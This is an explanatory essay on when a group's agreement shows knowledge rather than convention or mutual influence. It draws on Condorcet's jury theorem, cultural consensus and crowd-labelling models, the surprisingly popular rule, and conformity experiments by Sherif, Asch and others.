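Even if Kripke's solution worked, the agreement it relies on might not be a convention. Children who have practised only small sums go on to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, even though nobody has warned them against quus. This is most likely because human brains generalise in similar ways, which would make the agreement a product of shared physiology.

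### When is a new thing a planet?

The Edinburgh sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor took a more modest lesson from Wittgenstein, which they call *finitism*. A community has applied each of its terms to only a limited number of things. Any new thing resembles those in some ways and differs in others, and past usage does not determine which resemblances count, so people have to decide. Each decision then becomes a precedent for the next.

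Astronomers faced such a decision in 2005, when a team announced the discovery of Eris, a slightly more massive body beyond Pluto. They had called Pluto a planet since 1930, but they could not tell from that usage whether Eris was the tenth planet or Pluto should never have been called one. In August 2006 a committee of the International Astronomical Union proposed a definition based mainly on roundness, which would have included both. Later that month the members voted instead for a definition that also requires a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excludes both.

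Finitism describes this episode well, but most new cases don't need a vote. People agree that the next green emerald is green without deciding it together, because the inborn sense of similarity that Quine described leads everyone to classify most cases the same way. Barnes and Bloor accept that the world and human psychology influence how people apply their terms. They deny only that past usage compels the next application.

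The astronomers chose to base their vote on a physical difference that already existed. Each of the eight remaining planets has thousands of times the mass of everything else near its orbit, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of the other objects in its zone.

### What observers expect and what detectors find

If training affects how people classify what they see, it might also affect what they see. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn drew on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman. They showed people a series of playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. When they saw a wrong-coloured card only briefly, people confidently named it as a normal card. With longer looks they began to hesitate, and most eventually saw what was wrong, though a few never did.

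Kuhn argued that scientists, too, see partly what their theories have prepared them to see, which philosophers call *theory-laden* observation. People in the same profession may agree about what they observe because they had the same training. But most of Bruner and Postman's subjects eventually saw from the card itself that the hearts were black, so their expectations slowed them down but didn't determine what they finally saw.

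Scientists also have to assume some theory of how an instrument works when they use it. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that this can trap them in a circle, which he called the *experimenters' regress*. His main case began in 1969, when the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars in his laboratories had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other groups built their own bars and detected no waves.

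To decide who was right, physicists needed to know whose detectors worked. A working detector registers gravitational waves if strong enough waves are arriving, but the physicists disagreed about whether such waves were arriving. According to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Collins held that only an agreement from outside the experiments could break this circle.

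Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that physicists can break it by calibration. Physicists sent electrostatic pulses of known strength into the bars, and the critics' method of analysis detected them better than Weber's did. Weber also reported matching signals in data from his own detector and another group's, but the two sets of data had been recorded four hours apart. Nautilus calls the critics' results "far more credible" and dates the consensus against Weber to 1975.

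Collins answers that an electrostatic pulse is not a gravitational wave. Calibration assumes that a bar responds to both in the same way, and Weber could have held out longer if he had rejected this assumption. Collins also denies having said that the critics were irrational. He is right that the evidence did not force Weber to give up. But Weber would have had to suppose that real waves differed from the pulses in just the way that hid them from better detectors, and he would still have had to explain the four-hour mistake. Franklin seems right that the critics had good reasons, which is enough to explain the consensus without treating it as a convention.

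Physicists have since found a stronger check than calibration. In 2015 the American observatory LIGO picked up gravitational waves that were far too weak for Weber's bars to detect. In August 2017, detectors picked up waves from two colliding neutron stars, and 1.7 seconds later NASA's Fermi satellite registered a burst of gamma rays. Telescopes soon found a new glow in a galaxy in the same part of the sky. An agreement among gravitational-wave physicists about what counts as a good detector could not have made a satellite register gamma rays.

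### Classifications that change people

People can find out how others classify them and change as a result, whereas a quark behaves the same way whatever physicists call it. Hacking called such categories of people *interactive kinds*, and one of his main examples was multiple personality disorder. Psychiatrists thought it very rare in the early 1970s, but by the mid-1980s they had diagnosed thousands of patients. The early patients in this wave typically had two or three personalities, but Hacking reports that the average was 17 within a decade.

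His explanation is a loop in which therapists expected more personalities and looked for them, patients learned how someone with the condition behaves, and the new behaviour went into the next description of the disorder. Two psychiatrists in 1985 could have examined a patient separately, agreed on every symptom and described them all accurately, but still have been describing a pattern their profession had helped to produce. Having more psychiatrists examine more patients would not have revealed this, but a comparison with places where nobody used the diagnosis might have.

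Boyd's point that classifications work through ordinary causes applies here, since the patients' behaviour and distress were real. But a community can create a pattern, such as this disorder, without creating a convention in Lewis's sense. The patients were not coordinating with one another, and it would be odd to say that another illness would have served them about as well.

### Words, boundaries and facts

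"It's all convention" can be a claim about names, categories or facts, and Pluto illustrates all three. Pluto got its name because an eleven-year-old girl in Oxford suggested it in 1930 and astronomers adopted it. It stopped counting as a planet in 2006 because of where astronomers drew the boundary of that category. It takes about 248 years to orbit the Sun, regardless of what any community decides.

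Almost everyone accepts that words are conventional. Kripke's argument, despite its reputation, is also about what words and symbols mean. If it succeeds, the community helps to settle whether "+" stands for addition or quaddition, but not what 68 and 57 add up to.

Finitism gives good support to the thesis that category boundaries are partly conventional, especially where things vary by degrees or people have several purposes. Poincaré's disc supports a related thesis about description, since its physicists can choose how much of what they measure to attribute to space and how much to heat, as long as the two together match their readings.

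Very little here supports the thesis that facts in general are conventional. Quine's regress counts against it for logic, where it once looked most promising. Kuhn and Collins describe how scientists come to accept something as a fact, which doesn't settle whether it is one. Hacking does describe facts that depend on a community, but the community causes them by influencing people. Money is a better example, because a community's acceptance of something as money is part of what makes it money.

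People often point out that societies draw a line in different places, which may well be true, and conclude that there is nothing for them to be wrong about. That conclusion needs a separate argument for each kind of judgement. Such an argument is easy to make for rudeness and fails for Pluto's orbit, but it is much harder to tell whether one works for cruelty.

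## What can be learned from agreement alone?

Suppose an anthropologist knows nothing about a small town's mushrooms or swear words. She gives the residents a hundred true-false questions about which mushrooms are poisonous and another hundred about which words are rude. Without an answer key, she can still estimate how well each resident did, and what most of the correct answers are, from how often the residents agree with each other. The calculation is the same for both tests, which limits what she can learn from it about where the agreement comes from.

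### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest result of this kind in 1785. In his model, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Everyone has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of voting correctly. The votes are independent, so learning that one person is wrong doesn't change the probability that anyone else is. Condorcet proved that under these conditions a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and that its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

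| Group size | Chance the majority is right if *p* = 0.6 | Chance the majority is right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In a big enough group, the share of correct votes settles close to *p*. If *p* is 0.6, about 60 percent of the votes are correct, which is a majority. If *p* is 0.4, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

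Agreement alone can't show whether people are more often right or wrong. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions independently, and are each right 60 percent of the time, agree on 52 percent of them, because both are right on 36 percent and both are wrong on 16 percent. Two people who are each right 40 percent of the time also agree on 52 percent. So anyone who treats a majority as a guide to the truth is assuming that people do better than a coin toss on this kind of question.

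Condorcet also assumed that there is a correct answer to find, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the main metaphysical assumption of all such results. The answer doesn't have to be a fact of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even a moral fact constructed by a society would do, provided the society constructed it before the vote. Both a word's rudeness and a mushroom's toxicity are settled before people vote on them.

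### Errors that people share

Independence is the condition that most often fails. A secret ballot does not guarantee it, because two people who have never met may have read the same book, heard the same witness or learned the same misleading rule of thumb.

Suppose every forager in a region owns the same guidebook, which is right about 90 percent of mushrooms. Each forager reads the relevant entry correctly 80 percent of the time and otherwise gets the opposite answer. A single forager is then right 74 percent of the time, and if the foragers were independent, the majority of a large crowd would almost never be wrong. But because they share a guidebook, the majority will nearly always match it, and so will be right about 90 percent of the time, however many foragers join. A larger crowd is also more likely to be wrong about the mushrooms that the guidebook gets wrong.

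Considering each guidebook entry separately doesn't rescue the theorem. It makes the foragers' judgements independent, because once we know what the entry says, we can't predict one forager's misreading from another's. But the other condition then fails for the wrong entries, on which each forager is right only 20 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this tension as fundamental. The more shared influences we hold fixed to make people's judgements independent, the more likely we are to hold fixed one that misleads them all. In a later version of the theorem that takes this into account, larger groups still do better on the whole, but their reliability approaches the chance that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way.

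Even a small amount of shared error has a large effect. Suppose *n* raters each estimate some quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

If *n* raters were independent and each rating had variance σ², the variance of their mean rating would be σ²/*n*. When every pair of raters has correlation ρ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, so the group is equivalent to only *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent raters. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under 10. The additional 999,900 raters therefore add the equivalent of less than one independent rater.

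A correlation of 0.1 between raters' errors is easy to miss. If each rater gets 20 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, two raters will both be wrong on 4 percent of them if their errors are independent, and on 5.6 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Nobody can count these shared errors without already knowing the right answers. A list of votes also does not record whether people reached their views separately.

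### Marking a test without the answers

Anthropologists often have the same problem as the woman with the two question papers. They interview people about a way of life they don't yet understand, get conflicting answers, and can't tell who is best informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) offered a solution called the cultural consensus model. Its version for true-false questions later became known as the General Condorcet Model.

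The model makes three assumptions. The same answer key, a hidden set of correct answers, applies to everybody. Given the answer key, people's answers are independent of one another. Each person has a fixed competence *D*, the probability of knowing the answer to any given question. Someone who doesn't know the answer picks one of the *L* options at random. A person with a competence of 0.8 will therefore get 90 percent of true-false questions right on average, by knowing 80 percent and guessing correctly on half of the rest.

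Now take two people, *i* and *j*, and ask how often their answers match. With probability *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ they both know the answer, so they both give it. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a random guess has a 1 in *L* chance of matching whatever the other person says. So:

P(match) = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

The correct answer does not appear in this formula, so the anthropologist can calculate the product of two people's competences from how often they agree. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but three people form three pairs, and the three resulting equations are enough to find all three competences.

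Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo take a long true-false test. Because each question has two options, the product of any two people's competences is twice the rate at which their answers match, minus 1.

| Pair | Match rate | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence: 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64. Her competence is therefore 0.8, so Ben's is 0.8 and Cleo's is 0.6.

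Ana and Ben answer yes to a question, and Cleo answers no. Ana and Ben are each right 90 percent of the time, and Cleo is right 80 percent of the time. If the correct answer is yes, the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. If the correct answer is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008. An anthropologist who initially thought yes and no equally likely should give "yes" a probability of 0.162/0.170, or about 0.95.

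These sums would be the same whether the question was "Is this mushroom poisonous?" or "Is this word rude?" The anthropologist gets a match rate of 0.82 in either case, and she cannot tell from that number whether the agreement comes from the mushrooms or from the town's habits.

The equations have a second solution, in which the competences are −0.8, −0.8 and −0.6. Ana and Ben would then be wrong 90 percent of the time and Cleo 80 percent. They would match as often as before, but every answer in the key would be reversed. Romney and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that nobody's competence is negative. That assumption is safe for rude words, since it is hard to see how most of a town could be reliably wrong about which words the town minds. For mushrooms, it is a substantial assumption about how well people have learned from the world, and agreement does not support it.

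### What happened when people tried it

Romney and colleagues tested the model on questions whose answers they knew. They gave 41 students 40 true-false general-knowledge questions, such as whether Albany is the capital of New York. The competences they estimated from matches alone correlated at 0.93 with those they found by marking the papers. The model recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. With only four of the students, two of whom did rather poorly, it still recovered 37.

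The model's only wrong answer with the full group was about the film *Spartacus*. Most of the students accepted that the star's last name was Burton, but it was Douglas. The model cannot prevent this kind of mistake, because an error that most people share becomes part of its answer key. Romney and colleagues conceded that nobody can guard against such errors completely.

They also report two university examinations, where the correlations between the two ways of estimating competence were 0.978 and 0.89. These correlations are high, but the students had presumably learned the material in the courses being examined. The results show that the model can recover what a group has learned, but are weaker evidence that it can recover the truth when the group has learned from a bad source.

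Romney and colleagues then turned to a case with no official answers. In a Guatemalan town, 24 women had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. Before using the model, the researchers checked whether a single answer key could account for the pattern of agreement. If it can, one underlying factor, competence, should explain much more of the pattern than any other factor, and everyone should have a positive score on it. The women's answers easily met both conditions, with the first factor explaining 69 percent of the variation and the next explaining 8 percent. The average competence was 0.82, and the model classified every disease with a confidence above 0.9999.

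Polio, one of the diseases, is contagious, but 17 of the 24 women had classed it as not contagious. The answer key does the same, unless the other seven women were far more competent than the rest. The key may well be right about what these women jointly believed, which is what Romney and colleagues wanted it for. But a doctor who read 0.9999 as the probability that an answer is medically correct would be making a dangerous mistake.

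The confidence also depends on people's errors being independent. Suppose 100 people with a competence of 0.6 split 60 to 40 on a question. Each answer for the majority side multiplies the odds that it is right by 4, and each answer against it divides them by 4, so a lead of 20 gives odds of about a trillion to one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 people provide only about as much evidence as nine independent people, and the same split scaled down to nine gives odds of roughly 12 to 1.

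### More than one answer key

The Guatemalan women had also said whether each disease needed a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, a distinction that goes back to ancient Greek medicine. The check failed for these answers because the first two factors were almost the same size and many of the scores were negative. Romney and colleagues concluded that the women did not share a coherent set of beliefs on this question.

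In *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, Mueller and Veinott (2008) analysed the same answers with a method that allows for several answer keys at once, and found two groups of women. The groups agreed about the treatment of roughly half the diseases. For the rest, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold remedies for non-contagious ones, while the other did the reverse. The sample is small and the explanation was made after the fact, but the result shows that people who don't agree overall aren't necessarily answering at random. US senators disagree about trade unions, and the same method sorted their votes into four groups that followed party lines almost perfectly, without using data on party membership.

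In such cases it is hard to know what "the correct answer" would mean. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, call a consensus about something like leadership an "intersubjective truth" and accept that one population can hold several incompatible ones. That seems reasonable for leadership or for whether a tattooed face looks stylish, but absurd for polio, which can't be contagious for one group of women and not for another. Yet a statistician could find two answer keys about polio just as easily.

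The anthropologist Robert Aunger doubts that the method can even identify a culture's beliefs. In *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger 1999), he used interviews with 450 people in the Ituri Forest of central Africa about which foods they avoided. He repeatedly changed which people he included and how he coded their answers, and the consensus changed too. Random samples from a single ethnic group produced answer keys that differed almost as much as those from separate ethnic groups. We should expect some of this variation from small samples, and Aunger admits that other users of the method would consider his procedure irregular. But he is right that an anthropologist who saw only one of those samples would not have known how much the consensus depended on who was sampled.

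His better argument draws on a study in which Susan Weller, one of the model's inventors, and James Boster asked Americans to classify foods as hot or cold in the medicinal sense. The United States has no such tradition, but the Americans agreed with each other as much as members of a society that has one. They apparently judged by how spicy a food is and whether people serve it warm. An outsider who saw only the match rates would have concluded that Americans have a system of folk medicine.

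People can also agree because they perceive things in similar ways, as the bird names suggested. So a high match rate might come from a tradition, from shared physiology, from the animals themselves or from some mixture of these, and the model would describe all of them as cultural competence. (The differences in competence may not be real either. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) notes that the model reports some people as more competent than others even when everyone is equally competent, and offers a test for this.)

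### The same idea in data labelling

Engineers who train AI systems have much the same problem as anthropologists. Their raters often disagree about how to label an image or a comment, and checking every label would defeat the purpose of hiring them. Many engineers use a model that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed in 1979 for reconciling medical records.

Dawid and Skene's model also has a hidden correct label for each item, but it describes people's mistakes in more detail. Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they give each label to items of each true kind. A strict rater of online comments might have this one:

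| True label | Rater says "harmful" | Rater says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 5% |
| Fine | 30% | 70% |

A "fine" rating from this rater is strong evidence, because the rater is 14 times as likely to give it to a fine comment as to a harmful one, whereas the ratio for a "harmful" rating is only about 3 to 1. The cultural consensus model is the special case where a rater's mistakes are spread evenly across all the wrong answers.

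If we write *Y* for the hidden label, the probability of a particular set of labels from all the raters is:

P(labels) = Σₖ P(*Y* = *k*) × Πₘ P(rater *m*'s label | *Y* = *k*)

The multiplication assumes that the raters' labels are independent once the true label is known. A computer usually starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each rater's confusion matrix, uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

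This process might not lead to the right answer, because several combinations of true labels and confusion matrices might fit the same data. A model is *identifiable* if only one combination could have produced the data. In *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) prove that Dawid and Skene's model is identifiable under fairly realistic conditions. If, for each kind of item, some rater rarely mistakes other kinds for it, then it is enough to know how pairs of raters label the items they share, so not every rater has to label every item.

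This result is valuable because, if the model is correct, enough data will eventually reveal which raters are careless. But the proof recovers the hidden kinds only up to a reordering, so it can separate comments into two groups but does not identify which group is harmful. Engineers settle that by assuming that most raters are right more often than not, the same assumption that Condorcet needed and that Romney and colleagues used to exclude negative competence.

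The proof also assumes that a single hidden label explains the raters' agreement, but it doesn't show that this label is the one the engineers had in mind. Suppose all but one of the raters judge harm by looking for swear words, and differ only in how carefully they read. Then the hidden label that makes their answers independent is "contains a swear word". The model will find that label accurately, and it will give a poor confusion matrix to the one rater who notices politely worded threats. Ibrahim and colleagues call the independence assumption "debatable", though they add, correctly, that the model has proved very useful.

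### Asking people what others will say

All of these methods work poorly when a well-informed minority disagrees with everyone else. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) begins with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. About a third of a group of MIT students got the question right, according to an interview with McCoy in RetailWire.

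Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, since both sides were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They describe two imaginary questions on which people cast the same votes with the same levels of confidence, but the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. No formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

Their solution is to also ask each person to predict how other people will vote. The researchers then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer.

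To see why this might work, imagine two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital, and 90 percent of people say so. In the other it isn't, but 60 percent of people say it is. People know both percentages but don't know which world they live in, and at first they consider the two equally likely. Each person treats their own hunch as evidence. Those who lean towards yes give the first world a 60 percent probability, so they predict that 78 percent of people will say yes. Those who lean towards no give it only 20 percent, so they predict 66 percent.

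We live in the second world, so 60 percent vote yes and 40 percent vote no. On average, people predict that 73 percent will vote yes and 27 percent will vote no. The correct answer, "no", gets fewer votes than "yes" but more than people predicted. The rule works because everybody's prediction lies between the results expected in the two worlds, while the actual vote comes from only one of them.

Prelec and colleagues tried the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions, and it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. It helped most with state capitals, where it nearly halved errors, compared with a 14 percent reduction for general knowledge. They also asked dermatologists whether skin lesions were malignant, and asked gallery professionals and students to guess the prices of modern artworks. Most people assume that an unfamiliar painting is cheap, so the majority almost never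 recognised an expensive one. The rule corrected for this by accepting "expensive" when only about a quarter of people had chosen it.

The rule grew out of the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring system that Prelec published in 2004. It rewards people for accurately predicting others' answers and for giving an answer that is more common than predicted. The score for the answer itself is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the vote to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, this is about +0.4 for "no" and −0.2 for "yes".

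Prelec designed the system to encourage honesty on questions where nobody can check the answers, such as whether someone enjoyed a film. In the example above, people on each side expect more votes for their own answer than the other side does. If everyone else answers honestly, each person should therefore expect their honest answer to get more votes than the average prediction, and has no reason to lie. The "truth" in the name means sincerity, so someone who wrongly believes that Philadelphia is the capital still tells the truth in this sense by saying so.

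Prelec and colleagues use the surprisingly popular rule for a more ambitious aim, which is to find the correct answer. But their proof guarantees only the best answer given people's evidence, and they warn that this answer can be wrong if the evidence is misleading. The proof also assumes that people know roughly how others would vote in each possible world.

Suppose we ask people whether boiling makes a death cap safe to eat. One in five grew up in a family that said it does, and they expect 40 percent of the population to say yes. The rest have never heard the saying and expect only 5 percent to say yes. The average prediction is 12 percent, but 20 percent actually say yes, so "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer. It is wrong, and eating a boiled death cap can still be fatal. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer fails here because families would repeat the saying just as often whether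 or not it was true.

The rule can also succeed when the fact it finds depends on the community. If teenagers know that a new slang word is rude, and know that most adults are unaware of this, "rude" may well be surprisingly popular and correct. Similarly, a painting is worth a million dollars because buyers will pay that much for it, and the rule helped to find art prices in the same way that it found the capital of Pennsylvania.

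Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* counts it as a big advantage that people can use the method without learning the truth later, even on the morality of abortion. If "wrong" came out as surprisingly popular, this would show that more people hold that view than the group expected. To conclude that those people are better informed, we would have to assume that there is a moral fact to be informed about, and that people are more likely to judge abortion wrong if it really is. A conventionalist about morality would reject that assumption, and no number of further votes or predictions would settle the disagreement.

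## When does a group's consensus show knowledge rather than mutual influence?

When a hundred foragers agree about a mushroom, ninety-nine of them may have taken their opinion from the hundredth. Since the 1930s, psychologists have tested how much agreement can arise just from people hearing one another's answers, often by asking groups about things where there is little or nothing to know.

### A light that does not move

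In a completely dark room, a small, fixed point of light seems to wander. Psychologists call this the autokinetic effect. It suits experiments on agreement because the true distance the light moves is always zero. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, Sherif (1935) showed such a light to 19 people, one at a time, and asked each for 100 estimates of how far it moved. Each person's estimates settled into a range, but the ranges differed widely. One person's median estimate was 0.36 inches and another's was 9.62.

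Sherif then had people call out their estimates in groups of two or three. The median estimates of one pair had been 6.81 inches apart when each person judged alone. The gap fell to 1.5 inches in their first session together and to 0.34 inches in their third. People who started in a group agreed almost at once, and they largely kept to the group's figure when Sherif later tested them alone. Only about a quarter of the participants thought the others had influenced them.

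This suggests that their judgement had changed, since in the last session they had no partner to agree with. Hood and Sherif (1962) tested this more directly in *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus*. Each of 24 students sat in the dark while a confederate, whom they took for the previous participant, gave 18 estimates of how far a light had moved. Half the students heard estimates of 1 to 5 inches, and half heard 6 to 10. The confederate then left, and the students judged alone. Their median estimates were 3.98 inches in the group that had heard low estimates and 6.79 in the group that had heard high ones. On a later questionnaire about how far the light had usually seemed to move, the median answers were 3.88 and 7.00.

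Twenty-two of the 24 also said that the confederate had estimated too high or too low, which they would be unlikely to say if they were trying to be agreeable. The light probably did look different to the two sets of students, although the only evidence for this is what they reported afterwards.

In their first session, all three members of one of Sherif's groups most often gave the correct answer, that the light had moved zero inches. One of them explained that he had held a finger in front of the light and had not seen the light cross it. He was president of his fraternity and manager of the football team, and Sherif thought the other two had followed his lead. Before the next session, the experimenter told the group to keep still. Their most common answer rose to 4 inches and stayed there, even when each of them judged alone. The group reached a consensus both times, but only the agreement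 on zero was supported by a test of whether the light moved.

### Lines that anyone can judge

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Solomon Asch (1956) tested what people would do when the facts were plain. He asked groups of male students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The wrong lines were off by at least three-quarters of an inch, and people who judged alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. All but one of the students in each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant answered.

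The 123 participants answered correctly on 63.2 percent of those trials, although the experiment is famous as a demonstration of conformity. About a quarter of them went along with the majority at least eight times, but another quarter never did, and zero was the most common number of errors.

Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes interviews in which some of those who yielded to the majority said they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others had not wanted to spoil the results, or thought the disagreement revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. According to Hood and Sherif, most people who yield in such experiments later say that they did not see the lines as they had reported them. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found in 1955 that participants made fewer of these errors when they could answer anonymously. Anonymity would make no difference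 if the majority had changed how the lines looked. Asch's majorities therefore mainly changed what people said, sometimes what they believed, and probably seldom what they saw.

Asch also varied the size of the majority. Participants made errors on 3.6 percent of trials against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, but only 31.2 percent against fifteen. Many of those who yielded suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker. If the others were following the first speaker, fifteen opponents were hardly better evidence than three, and participants were right not to give them more weight. A single ally who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. A unanimous group may therefore include several people who would have disagreed if anyone else had.

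### Passing on a false belief

In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the moving light to test whether a group could keep a false belief after the people who planted it had gone. In one version, three confederates and one real participant judged the light together. The confederates said the light moved 15 or 16 inches, while people judging alone said about 4. After each round a newcomer replaced one member, starting with the confederates, so by the fourth round only real participants remained.

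MacNeil and Sherif (1976) report in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* that the estimates fell sharply towards the usual level. Each newcomer judged a little lower than the people they had learned from, then passed the lower figure on. According to a later paper reproduced on ethology.ru, some exaggeration still survived for several rounds after the last confederate left.

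MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted figure was too extreme and too narrow for anyone to accept. They repeated the experiment with confederates who gave estimates of either 9 to 15 inches or 15 to 21 inches. The table gives the median estimates in inches. The comparison groups never had any confederates, so their rounds are counted from the beginning.

| Rounds without confederates | Comparison groups | Planted 9–15 | Planted 15–21 |
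|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

Each condition had only two groups, so the exact figures are rough, but the moderate exaggeration clearly lasted longer than the extreme one. Because everyone answered aloud in front of others, these experiments can't separate judgement from politeness as well as Hood and Sherif's could. A real change in judgement seems likely with the moderate figures, but newcomers who heard 15 inches or more may partly have been going along with answers they did not believe.

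As the planted belief wore off, the groups' estimates fell towards the distance that human eyes and brains tend to produce in such a room. Their agreement came to reflect shared physiology, but it was still wrong about the light, because the true distance was zero and no condition's estimates came close to that.

Some traditions do not fade. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan in which three people, without communicating, had to pick numbers that added up to a target. The experimenters taught each group a procedure and then replaced its members one by one. Groups that started with a difficult procedure switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy one kept it for all eleven generations, although other procedures were just as easy. The easy procedures therefore fit the definition of a convention well. Because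 a procedure can last merely by being no worse than the alternatives, a tradition's age can be poor evidence that it is better.

### Hit songs

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied influence on a larger scale in 2006, with a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", which all started with no downloads, and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

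The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among visitors who saw no download counts, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another, so its success did not depend only on its quality. Quality still had some effect, since the songs that did best without the counts rarely did badly with them, and the worst rarely did well. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the counts, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity then became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

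Here people downloaded songs privately, so they had little reason to pretend, but their taste may not have changed much either. Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2012 and found that the download counts affected which songs people tried, but had almost no effect on whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. People were judging the songs for themselves, but from a selection influenced by other people's choices. Scientists could similarly each test a popular hypothesis carefully and never get round to testing its rivals.

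### Conventions that nobody planned

In all these experiments, people had something to judge, even if it was only how much they enjoyed a song. Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli ran an experiment in 2015 in which players had nothing to judge. They showed pairs of players a photograph of a face and asked each player to suggest a name for it. Players earned money if their names matched and lost some if they did not. They then saw their partner's suggestion and moved on to another partner. Nobody told them how many people were playing or asked the group to agree on a name.

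When players naming a face could meet anyone in the population, they settled on a single name, in groups as large as 96. When they met only a few fixed neighbours, different names often survived in different parts of the network. The face had no correct name until the players gave it one, so the question of whether judgement or speech changed does not really arise. Each player only tried to match the next partner, and this produced a rule for the whole population. Lewis thought conventions could begin in this way, without an agreement.

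Baronchelli and Centola, working with Douglas Guilbeault, reported in 2021 that large groups can converge on similar conventions even when they have no contact with each other. Participants worked out labels for unfamiliar, ambiguous shapes, either alone or in groups of up to 50. Individuals and small groups categorized the shapes very differently, while large groups arrived at very similar categories. The researchers found the same pattern in the United States and China.

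The arithmetic of Condorcet's theorem shows how this can happen, though the researchers' model is more elaborate. Suppose 60 percent of people think a blob looks like a crab, 40 percent think it looks like a rabbit, and every group adopts its majority's label. Two separate groups of three will choose the same label 54 percent of the time, rising to about 96 percent for two separate groups of 101.

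This complicates any argument from similar categories to a common world. Two large societies both call the blob a crab because each turned the same mild preference into a rule. Four people in ten saw a rabbit, and they were not mistaken. The preference must have some source, such as the outline of the blob, human vision, or similar childhood picture books, so the match is still evidence that the two societies have something in common. But it doesn't show that the world contains a boundary where they drew one, or even that most individuals felt strongly about it.

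The problem is less serious for the Fore's bird names, because their categories support predictions about birds. Calling the blob a crab only helps predict what other people will call it.

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli ran the naming game with populations of language models. Each agent saw a record of its own recent rounds, chose a letter from a list, and scored points if its partner had chosen the same one. The populations settled on shared conventions without central direction, as people had. They also favoured some letters over others, even when single agents showed no preference between them in their first choice. The bias came from how the agents reacted to their successes and failures, so testing them individually at the start would have missed it. Agents built on the same model are also far from independent, so if several such populations reach the same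 answer, their agreement may only reflect a quirk of that model.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) argues that a consensus's value as evidence depends on what best explains it. When someone hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese and a small hole under the cupboard, the best explanation is a mouse. Likewise, we can infer that experts are probably right when their knowledge explains their agreement better than anything else does, including their influence on one another.

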